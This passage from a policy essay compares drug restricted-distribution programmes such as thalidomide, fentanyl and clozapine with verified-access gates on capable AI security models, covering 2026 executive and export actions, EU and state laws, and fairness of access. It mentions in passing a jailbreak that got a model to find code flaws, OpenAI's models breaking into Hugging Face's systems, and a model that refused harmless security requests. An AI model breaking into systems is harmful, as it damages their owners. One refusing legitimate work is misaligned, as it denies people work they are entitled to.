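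But a longer gate would not solve the problem, because Anthropic can't delay its rivals' models. Speeding up repairs would do more good. In August the company offered $35 million in credits to organisations that repair open-source software or automate the work. The credits pay for using Claude, which can draft patches, but the scarce resource is the time of people who can judge whether a report is real and a patch is safe. Anthropic had earlier given $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, which can use it to pay people.

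Drug regulators can lift a restriction when they decide it has served its purpose, as the FDA did with iPLEDGE's 19-day wait, but a gate on an AI model may stop working while thousands of flaws are still unfixed. The dashboard's count of 629 repairs overstates the protection achieved so far, because a patch helps only those who install it, and the dashboard doesn't show how many have.

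## Detecting and punishing breaches

Under American drug law, the manufacturer is responsible for finding and responding to breaches by doctors, pharmacies and patients, and the FDA oversees the manufacturer. AI companies monitor the users of their own access programmes, but no federal agency has a standing duty to oversee the companies.

### The law behind restricted distribution

The FDA approved thalidomide under rules it issued in December 1992, when it explained that the company would agree to the restrictions at the time of approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011), the agency may withdraw approval after a hearing if use of the drug shows that the restrictions are inadequate to assure safety, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Other grounds concern the company's conduct. For biological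 products such as vaccines, the Code's *Withdrawal procedures* lists breaking the agreed restrictions and promoting the product with false or misleading material.

Withdrawing a drug is a severe penalty that hurts patients as well as the company. If the FDA had withdrawn thalidomide over the one exposure that STEPS recorded, thousands of cancer patients would have lost the drug. Companies know that a regulator with only this penalty will rarely use it.

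The 2007 law that created REMS gave the FDA smaller penalties and regular information. The fullest plain account is *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety* (2013), by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). For the most dangerous drugs, the FDA can require trained or certified prescribers, certified pharmacies, dispensing only in settings such as hospitals, evidence that the patient can use the drug safely, continued monitoring, and a patient registry. STEPS already had all of these except the limit on settings.

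The manufacturer has to run the programme and assess whether it works. Assessments are normally due 18 months, three years and seven years after approval, but the FDA often wants one every six or 12 months for the riskiest drugs. The manufacturer may also have to audit pharmacies or keep a database of everyone it has certified.

If a manufacturer breaks these rules, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 for each violation and up to $1 million in a single proceeding, or $10 million if the violations continue. It can also deem the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship. The fines are modest for a successful drug. A $1 million fine comes to 50 cents for each of the roughly 2 million isotretinoin prescriptions that American pharmacies filled in 2022. Losing the right to sell is a much stronger threat, but, like withdrawal, it also deprives patients of their treatment.

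All these penalties fall on manufacturers. When a doctor or pharmacist ignores the rules, the manufacturer is responsible for withdrawing their certification, which means turning away a customer.

### What the inspector general found

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined the first four years of REMS. The FDA approved 199 programmes between March 2008 and December 2011, most of which required only a leaflet for patients. Only 32 restricted how a drug could be prescribed, dispensed or used. By the end of 2011, 57 programmes had been due for at least one assessment, and the inspectors studied the 49 that the FDA had reviewed.

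| Type of programme | Met all goals | Did not meet all goals | FDA could not tell | FDA reached no conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Letters to doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Patient leaflet only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

The 19 programmes with restrictions included those for thalidomide, its close relative lenalidomide, and isotretinoin. The FDA concluded that only one of the 19 was meeting all its goals, so it did not reach that conclusion for at least two of these three.

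The shortfalls are less alarming than they sound, because most of the goals concerned knowledge. The FDA found that patients didn't understand the risks well enough in 14 of the 21 programmes that fell short, and that prescribers didn't in 12. A programme can miss those goals and still prevent most of the harm. The thalidomide programme had recorded only one exposure by the end of 2004, although surveys showed uneven knowledge of its rules.

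More worryingly, 23 of the 49 assessments lacked information the FDA had asked for. One manufacturer left out how many pharmacies had lost their authorisation for breaking the rules, and how much of the drug it had shipped compared with what patients had ordered. A regulator would need both figures to spot breaches and diversion. The FDA's reviewers recommended notifying the manufacturer of an incomplete assessment in only six of the 23 cases.

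Ten assessments arrived between 3 and 70 days late. Seven of the 19 assessments for restricted drugs also lacked the legally required account of how far the restrictions were meeting the programme's goal. The FDA had taken no enforcement action over any assessment since the programme began.

Fining a company over a report that came 17 days late, the median delay, would probably have been excessive. The FDA's response to recurring problems is harder to defend. In 11 programmes, its reviewers had identified a total of 22 weaknesses that might reduce protection for patients, and 19 reappeared in the next assessment. The agency discussed changes with the manufacturers of 16 of the 21 programmes that were not meeting their goals. It did not do so with the other five, although it may have suggested better surveys or teaching materials to some of those five.

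Part of the cause was a gap in the law. The FDA could punish a company for submitting an assessment late, but not for omitting data requested in the agency's assessment plan, because those plans were not binding. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA seek the power to enforce them. The FDA said the idea deserved consideration if Congress reopened the law, but didn't say whether it agreed. The Office of Inspector General closed the recommendation as implemented in March 2025, 12 years later. The closure doesn't show that Congress granted the power, because the recommendation was only to seek it.

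The FDA was also behind on its own duties. By the end of 2011 it had carried out only one of its required yearly evaluations of restricted programmes, the one for isotretinoin. It said it had been busy setting up the new system and that a programme has to run for some time before anyone can judge it. The FDA aimed to review an assessment within 60 days when it didn't need to discuss changes with the manufacturer. It missed that target in 28 of 29 cases, although the average was only 73 days.

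These were the system's first years, and the FDA has since become more active, at least on isotretinoin. But the inspectors' findings show that a regulator can go years without getting enough information about breaches to act, even when the law requires that information.

### Fast-acting fentanyl

Two of the 19 restricted drugs, Abstral and Onsolis, contained fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than morphine, in forms that the lining of the mouth absorbs within minutes. They were meant for cancer patients who had sudden severe pain despite taking other opioids around the clock. These patients had developed a tolerance to opioids, but the same dose could stop the breathing of someone who hadn't.

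In 2012 the manufacturers of all such products joined a single REMS. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, as they did for thalidomide, but the pharmacist had no equivalent of the pregnancy test, and nothing in the system verified that a patient was tolerant to opioids.

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) drew on the FDA's files on the programme. It reported that surveys had found most prescribers and pharmacists aware of the rule that only opioid-tolerant patients should receive the drug. Yet an analysis of insurance claims indicated that between about 35% and 55% of patients were not opioid-tolerant. The range is probably wide because claims show which prescriptions patients filled, not how their bodies respond to opioids, so the result depends on how an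 analyst defines tolerance.

Surveys showed that doctors knew the rule, but claims data, which recorded what they did, revealed that many prescribed the drug anyway. In December 2020, when the programme was more than eight years old, the FDA required doctors to document a patient's tolerance with each outpatient prescription and the manufacturers to set up a patient registry.

Thalidomide's manufacturer could not have missed a breach on this scale, at least among women who were already pregnant, because a missing pregnancy test result stopped the supply. The fentanyl programme relied on enrolment, and enrolled doctors could prescribe to almost anyone. Like the fentanyl programme, AI access programmes rely mainly on enrolment, although an AI provider can see the requests.

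### Who polices an AI access programme

An AI provider decides most questions about its own programme under its own terms of service.

| Question | Thalidomide in the United States | Verified access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | The manufacturer proposes them and the FDA approves them | The provider, with the US government involved in some cases |
| Who sees the records? | The manufacturer, which reports to the FDA | The provider |
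| Who learns of a breach? | Doctors report pregnancies to both the FDA and the manufacturer | The provider, unless a law requires a report or somebody makes the breach public |
| What can a user lose? | Supply or certification | Access |
| What can the supplier lose? | Money, or the right to sell | Depends on where it operates |

In practice, the two systems differ most in who learns of a breach. A doctor whose patient became pregnant on thalidomide had to tell the FDA directly, so Celgene could not have hidden the case. No one with a similar duty stands between an AI provider and its customers. When outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, the public learned of it from journalists, and only Anthropic and its supplier had the records that could establish what happened.

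The provider has strong reasons to stop misuse, since a large attack carried out with its model would damage its reputation and probably bring regulation. But it also has reasons to keep small breaches quiet, because each one casts doubt on its safeguards, and to be lenient with a large customer. Celgene had the same mixed motives, which is one reason Congress did not leave enforcement entirely to manufacturers.

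Providers can impose only mild penalties on users: suspending an account or restricting what it can do. A company that depends on the model would take that threat seriously. Closing an account limits further damage, but it doesn't deter a criminal who needs the model only once.

Prosecution is a stronger deterrent, but only governments can prosecute. An executive order of June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computer systems, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Hacking was already a crime, so the order changes how much attention prosecutors give it. They will often need the AI provider's logs to make a case, but the provider may have deleted them after 30 days.

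### The executive order of 2 June 2026

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was the Trump administration's first attempt to deal directly with the security risks of the most capable AI models. The president had been due to sign a similar order on 21 May, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office, but cancelled at short notice. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the reversal to a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

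Some officials had described the plan as an "FDA for AI". The signed order rules that out by barring any interpretation that would authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. They were also to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

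A participating developer lets the government examine such a model for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90. Press reports, including the Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), described this as a review before public release. Mondaq's legal commentary, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, places the review earlier, before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, which would put it before the access programme opens.

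The order also lets developers and the government jointly choose which trusted partners get early access. This provision is the most relevant to gated access, but according to Mondaq, the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. A drug company, by contrast, knows what qualifies a pharmacy because the FDA has approved and published the conditions.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, welcomed the voluntary approach but objected to the discretion it gave the NSA's director. He warned that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Anthropic and OpenAI praised the order.

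Ten days later the government did act against Anthropic, though it did not use the order to do so.

### The directive that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

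The government relied on export controls, the laws that restrict the sale of sensitive technology to other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and describes it as the first known use of these powers against a particular AI model. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the directive could apply to people who never left the United States.

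Nationality is a poor substitute for a safe-use condition. Under the directive, an American criminal could have kept access to the models while a French engineer at an American hospital lost it. In practice, Anthropic cut everyone off rather than sort its customers by nationality. Sorting them would have been difficult because many people reach the models through other companies' software, which may not record their citizenship.

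Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

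Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. When it launched Fable 5, it had said that no provider could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company relied on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and on monitoring to catch those that worked. Anthropic said that new releases would practically stop if the government held every company to the same standard.

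The practice of drug regulators supports this argument, since the FDA kept both thalidomide and isotretinoin on sale despite fetal exposures.

The comparison is limited because a jailbreak that works once may work for anyone who copies it, so a regulator who sees a single demonstration has more reason to act quickly. Whether this one justified a shutdown depends on what it could unlock, which seems to be very little, judging by Anthropic's description. But Anthropic had an interest in the answer, and it had received only verbal evidence from the government, so it may not have known the whole case against it. Nobody outside could check either side's claims.

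Before the FDA withdraws a drug under the 1992 rules, it has to hold a hearing. In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard, but must then promptly offer the company a hearing. The directive to Anthropic took effect the day it arrived and gave no reasons that the company could answer. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

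The directive was also crude. A regulator like the FDA could have ordered Anthropic to tighten a filter, report monthly on jailbreaks or limit one feature. Export controls let the government stop access but gave it no continuing role in running the programme. The voluntary scheme might have provided such a role, but the agencies had until the beginning of August to design it.

Later in June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. This resembled the executive order's arrangement, in which developers and the government choose the early users together, although participation under the order was voluntary. The limits had ended by August, when GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's public model and Anthropic was offering businesses a service that uses Mythos 5 to scan their code.

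### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider if it refuses.

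These duties depend on the model, not on how many people can use it. A company that offers a dangerous model only to vetted European customers would probably still have to meet them. But the Act doesn't specify who should qualify for access or what evidence a provider must collect, so the Commission can examine whether a programme controls the risk without having approved its rules beforehand.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours and maximum penalties of $1 million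 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state law is certain to survive. The National Law Review notes that the White House has issued executive orders meant to halt state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress or the courts could override one.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, commits the companies to internal controls and an outside auditor. An auditor could examine how a company approves and monitors its verified users, and so provide some of the independent scrutiny that access programmes lack. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that broke its promise would face criticism rather than a fine.

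| Measure | Binding? | What it can do about access programmes |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Gives the government a part in choosing early users |
| US export-control directive, June 2026 | Yes, while it lasted | Cut off access by nationality |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Requires reports of serious incidents and allows fines or restrictions |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Requires reports of critical incidents and allows fines |
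| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California, with a shorter deadline and higher fines |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Commits companies to an outside auditor |

The laws are weakest on small breaches. A group reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a contractor, and Anthropic would probably have had no duty to report it in California. The state counts unauthorised access to a model's parameters as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, and the group neither obtained the parameters nor, as far as anyone knows, hurt anybody. The other kinds of critical incident involve harm on a very large scale, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. In the EU, a serious incident means harm such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical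 infrastructure, so unauthorised use alone would probably not count either. Companies that sign a voluntary EU code of practice are also expected to report a serious breach of a model's cybersecurity, such as stolen parameters, within five days.

Even the attack on Hugging Face might have fallen outside California's definition. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the state's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe.

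Drug regulators also count breaches that harmed nobody. Makers of generic thalidomide, for example, must send the FDA yearly figures on unauthorised dispensing. An equivalent rule for AI would require providers to report how many verified accounts they closed for misuse, how many were stolen, and how long each breach lasted before they noticed it. A regulator could use those figures to tell whether a programme was getting worse before a large breach occurred.

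## What gates cost legitimate users, and who gains from them

Breach counts measure how many people a gate wrongly let through, but not how many it wrongly kept out. In 2025, concern about patients wrongly kept out helped persuade the FDA to abolish one of its oldest gates, the programme for the antipsychotic clozapine, although the drug was no less dangerous than before. The case tests the last premise of the argument for sale under conditions, which is that the burdens fall fairly and that whoever can exclude users holds that power fairly.

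### Clozapine and the blood test

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for people with schizophrenia who don't get better on other drugs, and they make up between a fifth and a third of patients. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, describes the trial behind clozapine's approval, in which all the patients had already tried at least three antipsychotics. Within six weeks, 30% of those on clozapine responded, compared with 4% of those on another antipsychotic. A later trial followed 956 patients at high risk of suicide. Over two years, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or needed hospital care because of an imminent risk of suicide, compared with 32% on the newer drug olanzapine.

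Clozapine can also cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. By the end of 1986, doctors around the world had reported 112 cases, of which 35% were fatal. In American trials before approval, 15 of 1,743 patients developed it, implying a first-year risk of about 1.3%.

The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that prescribers, pharmacists and patients registered and every patient had a weekly blood count. Pharmacists could not supply the drug without the test, a rule known as "no blood, no drug". Anyone who had once had severe neutropenia could never take clozapine again. A compulsory programme made sense then, because psychiatrists didn't routinely order or interpret blood counts.

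By August 1997, doctors had reported 585 cases under weekly testing, and about 3% of these patients had died. Part of the fall from 35% may be because weekly tests also detect cases that would have cleared up unnoticed. But the drop is so large that early detection almost certainly saved lives.

The danger is greatest in the first months. Novartis, the manufacturer, analysed the records of 96,821 American patients in 1997.

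| Time since starting clozapine | Severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| First 6 months | 8.6 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 0.7 |
| 2 to 3.5 years | 0.4 |
| 3.5 to 5.5 years | 0.2 |

Even the lowest rate is roughly 30 to 70 times that of the general population. Novartis estimated that if testing stopped after six months, the rate would be 3.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years. That is close to the rate for sulfasalazine and less than half the rate for ticlopidine, two drugs sold without compulsory blood tests. In 1997 the FDA's advisers recommended making tests optional after the first year. The agency refused, but it cut testing to every two weeks after six months of treatment and, in 2005, to every four weeks after a year.

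For 26 years the programme also kept out some patients for no good medical reason. Many people of African or Middle Eastern descent have naturally low counts of these white cells, a harmless trait called benign ethnic neutropenia. According to the FDA's briefing paper, it affects an estimated 20% to 50% of people of African descent. The programme applied one threshold to everyone, so many African Americans could not start clozapine or had to stop. The FDA introduced a separate threshold in 2015 and also ended the lifetime ban on restarting the drug. Black patients are still less likely than white patients to receive clozapine. Some researchers suspect that low counts still deter doctors from prescribing it, though they haven't tested that explanation.

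### The failed launches of 2015 and 2021

By 2008 there were six clozapine programmes, one for each manufacturer's version, and doctors had to register separately for each version they prescribed. The FDA decided in 2012 to merge them. When the single programme opened in September 2015, the manufacturers had to transfer 50,000 registered prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patient records. The website had technical faults, callers waited a long time for help, and many patients had their treatment interrupted.

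The FDA responded by leaving much of the programme unenforced. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would be refused clozapine if the system required a current blood result on file. Some of those patients had normal results that nobody had entered, so the agency never turned that check on. It began enforcing registration for doctors and pharmacies only in February 2019.

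In November 2021 the manufacturers moved the clozapine programme to a new contractor, a month before iPLEDGE made a similar change. The old records had so many duplicates and gaps that every doctor, pharmacy and patient had to re-register. Many patients again lost access to their treatment, and that month the FDA stopped enforcing the main requirements. It was still not enforcing them in October 2024, when roughly a third of outpatients on clozapine were getting it outside the programme. By then eight companies backed the programme and one was leaving, according to the manufacturers' joint group, CPMG, in its *Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2024).

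Pharmacists could therefore dispense clozapine without checking anything, and the FDA would not object, but many still refused. Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes Overwhelmingly to Abolish Clozapine REMS* (2024) reports that dozens of patients and relatives told the FDA's advisers about relapses, self-harm and suicide after a pharmacy had turned patients away, often when they had done the blood test. Brian Barnett, a psychiatrist at the Cleveland Clinic, blamed pharmacists' ingrained habit of "no blood, no drug". Some large pharmacy chains imposed stricter rules than the programme did.

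This testimony can't show how common such cases were, because people who have suffered are more likely to come forward. It does show that a regulator can't remove a gate just by announcing that it won't enforce the rules. A refusal is also unusually dangerous with clozapine, because stopping suddenly can bring psychosis back quickly, and after an interruption the patient has to restart on a lower dose.

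### The corrected estimate

The FDA reported that 64,208 patients got clozapine through exceptions, which let a pharmacist dispense the drug when a patient had not met every condition. This figure comes from an erratum to its briefing paper (FDA, 2024). The erratum withdrew an earlier statement that more than 45,000 patients a year could have had their treatment withheld or delayed if the programme had enforced all its conditions.

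The new figure comes from reports covering July 2021 to May 2024, so it is not a yearly rate. It counts patients whom the exceptions protected, not patients who went without the drug, and equals about two-fifths of all patients enrolled by the end of that period. Strict enforcement would not have stopped treatment for all of them, because some doctors would have sent in the missing form. But the figure leaves out patients whose pharmacist refused to use an exception and people whose doctor never offered clozapine because of the paperwork.

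The last group may be the largest. About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that did not respond to other drugs. The programme can't be the only reason for that gap. Clozapine can also cause seizures, heart inflammation and blocked bowels, and many patients refuse regular blood tests. In one survey of 164 psychiatrists in training, only 18% felt very comfortable starting a patient on it.

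### Why the FDA kept the tests and dropped the gate

The FDA asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors understood it better, and whether they tested their patients. The best data on risk came from a study of 6,488 patients who started clozapine in the health system for American military veterans between late 1999 and 2023. The FDA (2024) reports that about 0.4% of them had severe neutropenia within a year, and that 48 developed it during treatment or within 30 days of stopping. Clozapine definitely caused one death and may have contributed to another.

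Most of these patients were men, with an average age of 50, so the rate may not apply to everyone. The veterans' system keeps its own clozapine registry, and about 72% of the patients who stayed on the drug for at least three months had 11 or more blood counts in that time. The study therefore shows clozapine's safety under close monitoring.

Two other studies used insurance and hospital data from ordinary practice. New patients should have had about four tests a month, but the median was 2.1 in one study and 3.1 in the other. In both, roughly 37% had no recorded test in the month before starting, although claims data can miss tests. Yet the researchers found very few deaths or hospital admissions. The FDA's staff could not say how much the programme itself had contributed, because it had never fully operated.

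In a survey of 196 physicians who had prescribed clozapine, nearly 60% said the programme's requirements had delayed treatment, but 77% thought blood counts clinically necessary and about two-thirds thought the benefits of certification and compulsory testing outweighed the drawbacks. The survey left out doctors whom the programme had deterred from ever prescribing the drug, so it probably understates dissatisfaction.

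On 19 November 2024 the advisers voted 14 to 1 that doctors should no longer have to document blood results, or pharmacists verify them, before the drug was dispensed. By the same margin they opposed compulsory education for prescribers and pharmacists. The dissenter, the psychiatrist Walter Dunn, wanted to keep compulsory tests for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. His proposal would have exempted long-term patients, but nearly all the existing controls would have had to stay in place for new ones. The FDA's staff had warned that without certified pharmacies none of the other conditions could be enforced.

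The clozapine programme ended on 13 June 2025. The FDA (2025) still recommends the same schedule of blood counts, and the drug keeps its prominent warning. The agency judged that the tests protect patients, that doctors now know to order them, and that the paperwork sometimes kept people from the drug. A doctor who doesn't receive a result can now weigh the risk of one missed test against the risk of stopping treatment. In the veterans' study, severe neutropenia occurred at about one case per 1,000 patient-years from the second to the fifth year, or one in 12,000 in any given month. The risk would be somewhat higher without tests, because doctors stopped the drug in some patients with milder neutropenia. Even so, it is hard to justify withholding a month's clozapine from a stable patient over a missing form.

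This reasoning does not carry over easily to thalidomide. A clozapine patient who skips a test endangers mainly herself, whereas a woman who skips a pregnancy test may harm a child. Thalidomide's danger to a fetus also doesn't fade after the first few months of treatment. An acne patient who waits a few weeks for isotretinoin loses much less than someone whose psychosis returns.

### Privacy and the burden on women

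Preventing harm to a child justifies some intrusion, but critics of STEPS and iPLEDGE say the programmes go further than they need to. Under iPLEDGE, a woman taking isotretinoin must tell her doctor and a central database which contraceptives she uses, or that she abstains from sex with men. A girl under 18 also needs a parent's consent, and she may not want that parent to know about her sex life. Women with religious objections to contraception can take part only by promising abstinence. Both programmes warned at length about birth defects but said little about the risks of contraceptives. Hormonal pills can cause blood clots, as thalidomide can.

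Critics also find the rules inconsistent. When iPLEDGE began, other drugs with the FDA's strongest pregnancy warning, such as methotrexate, had no comparable programme. Some doctors avoided iPLEDGE by treating acne with acitretin, a related drug whose label tells women to avoid pregnancy for three years after stopping it. The programme may therefore have increased the risk of birth defects for those patients.

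The manufacturers reported that 137,415 women who could become pregnant registered with iPLEDGE in 2006, but only 91,894 received at least one prescription. Some of the other third were still in the compulsory first month, and others may have changed their minds. But the programme had no way to distinguish women who decided against isotretinoin from those who couldn't get through the process.

Defenders can answer that the rules before 1998 were much harsher. Under the earlier research protocol for ENL, a woman who could become pregnant had to be sterilised or stay in the leprosy hospital to get thalidomide. NIH's *Thalidomide* (1997), the official summary of a federal workshop, records that Cynthia Pearson of the National Women's Health Network found this unacceptable. She accepted written consent and a pregnancy test before treatment, but warned that repeated tests don't prevent pregnancy,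 that many insurers didn't pay for contraception, and that some women who ovulate are lesbian or celibate. STEPS met the last objection by accepting abstinence, and it let women take the drug at home.

Defenders also point out that men had to enrol, that iPLEDGE identified patients by code, and that voluntary warnings had left many women untested. These points justify requiring a pregnancy test better than recording a woman's contraceptives, which no pharmacist can verify. They also depend on the programmes having prevented exposures, and the studies of iPLEDGE are too weak to show how many it prevented. Some burdens had no good defence, and the FDA removed several of them from iPLEDGE in 2026.

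### Celgene and the makers of generics

Patients bore the burdens of STEPS, while Celgene controlled who could buy the drug, including whether its competitors could. To win approval, a generic manufacturer must show that its version releases the same amount of drug into the blood as the original, so it needs samples of the original. It can normally buy them from a wholesaler, but under STEPS it had to ask Celgene.

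In 2014 the generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene, accusing it of using the safety limits on Thalomid and Revlimid (lenalidomide) as a pretext to refuse samples, according to Life Sciences IP Review's *Celgene settles antitrust class action for $55m*. Celgene's safety argument was plausible, because test samples from thalidomide's American licensee had harmed children in the early 1960s, but a company that only wanted to protect its profits could make the same argument.

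Law360's *Mylan Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Celgene Corporation* traces the case. In June 2014 the Federal Trade Commission warned the court that abuse of a drug safety programme could violate antitrust law. The judge allowed the suit to go ahead, and in March 2015 an appeals court refused to review that decision early. The judge later indicated that Celgene could probably be liable only for its conduct after Mylan had approval for its testing protocols. That limit is sensible, because Celgene's safety argument was much weaker once Mylan had an approved plan for handling the drug.

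Celgene agreed in July 2019 to pay Mylan $62 million, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Celgene resolves cancer drug antitrust case with Mylan* (2019), and no jury decided whether it had broken the law. The payment equaled about five days' sales of the two drugs, which reportedly earned $4.5 billion a year. Celgene was about to merge with Bristol-Myers Squibb, and Fierce Pharma's *Wiping its slate ahead of BMS buy, Celgene to pay $117M* suggests that it wanted to resolve the litigation first, so the payment is not good evidence that it broke the law. Celgene also agreed to settle a separate suit by patients and health insurers for $55 million, but withdrew after 80 plaintiffs opted out to sue on their own, according to ChemDiv's *Celgene backs out of $55M class action settlement*.

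Celgene also held patents on STEPS, its system for protecting fetuses from thalidomide. Pink Sheet's *Celgene In Licensing "Discussions" On Thalomid Risk Management Patents* reports that these patents were blocking stricter plans to protect fetuses from isotretinoin, and that Celgene saw a chance to earn licensing fees.

In December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets a generic maker sue a manufacturer that refuses to sell it samples on reasonable commercial terms. For a drug under restricted distribution, the generic maker must first get FDA authorisation, which requires adequate safeguards for its tests. The manufacturer then has 31 days to supply the samples. If it refuses without a good reason, a court can order the sale, award legal costs and add a penalty of up to the manufacturer's revenue from the drug during the delay. The Act shields the manufacturer from liability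 for how the generic maker uses the samples, which answers the main safety objection. The Act also made it easier for generics to have a separate safety programme, as generic thalidomide now does.

Under the Act, the FDA decides whether a competitor can handle the drug safely, and the manufacturer no longer has a veto. No American law does the same for access to AI models.

### Which defenders get the best AI tools

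AI companies decide who is trustworthy enough to use their most capable models, and some applicants compete with one another. Axios' June 2026 article *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that access to these models has become a competitive advantage for security firms, alongside talent and data. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also notes that selective access lets AI companies limit misuse and still earn money from these models.

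Since then, both companies have published criteria and opened applications, so a firm no longer needs to know the right person. They still make the decisions themselves, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. A security firm that loses access while its rival keeps it could lose customers. Neither company has announced an independent appeals process. Under STEPS, a patient whose doctor refused to prescribe thalidomide could ask another registered doctor. A rejected firm can try the other AI provider, but that helps only if that provider's model is good enough.

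The companies' own products add a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells code scanning to businesses, including scans by Mythos, while it decides which outside security products can use its models. So far it seems to hold its own product and approved outside ones to a similar standard, since customers can't direct the model in either case. But outsiders can't check whether it treats two similar applicants alike, just as Mylan couldn't test Celgene's reasons without going to court.

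Smaller defenders are at a disadvantage even under fair criteria. A large bank already has the kind of paperwork that Anthropic's middle tier requires, while an independent researcher can get only the lowest tier from either company. In Anthropic's test, the model rarely completed an attack at that tier. Most defensive work doesn't require an attack, but people who find flaws for a living often have to prove that those flaws can be exploited.

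Being denied access to a capable AI model may also do more harm than being denied thalidomide did. Leprosy patients who couldn't get thalidomide were no worse off because others could. But an organisation without a capable model may become a more attractive target when others use one to repair their systems, since criminals tend to look for easy victims. Widely used software is an exception, because a repair that a large company pays for also protects the small clinic that installs it.

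Foreign defenders also face the risk that the US government, which helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier, will intervene, as it did in June 2026. A country that wanted thalidomide could make its own and run its own controls, as Brazil did, but a foreign hospital that loses access to Mythos may have to use a less capable open-weight model instead.

The companies have responded mainly by widening access. Both now accept individual applicants for their lowest tiers, and their public models do more of the ordinary defensive work for people who don't qualify for a tier. In June Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and would redirect some legitimate security work to a weaker model. The next version flagged fewer harmless requests. The change resembles lowering clozapine's blood-count threshold for people with naturally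 low counts, because in both cases a better test reduces wrongful refusals without giving everyone access.

Subsidies are the other answer. Anthropic's credits and cash grants help the people who repair open-source software, and through them everyone who uses it. They do much less for a clinic with no security staff, because it has nobody to apply for access or read the results. Such a clinic would probably gain more from a security firm that uses the model on its behalf, so the choice of approved firms matters more.

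### Who speaks for the people at risk

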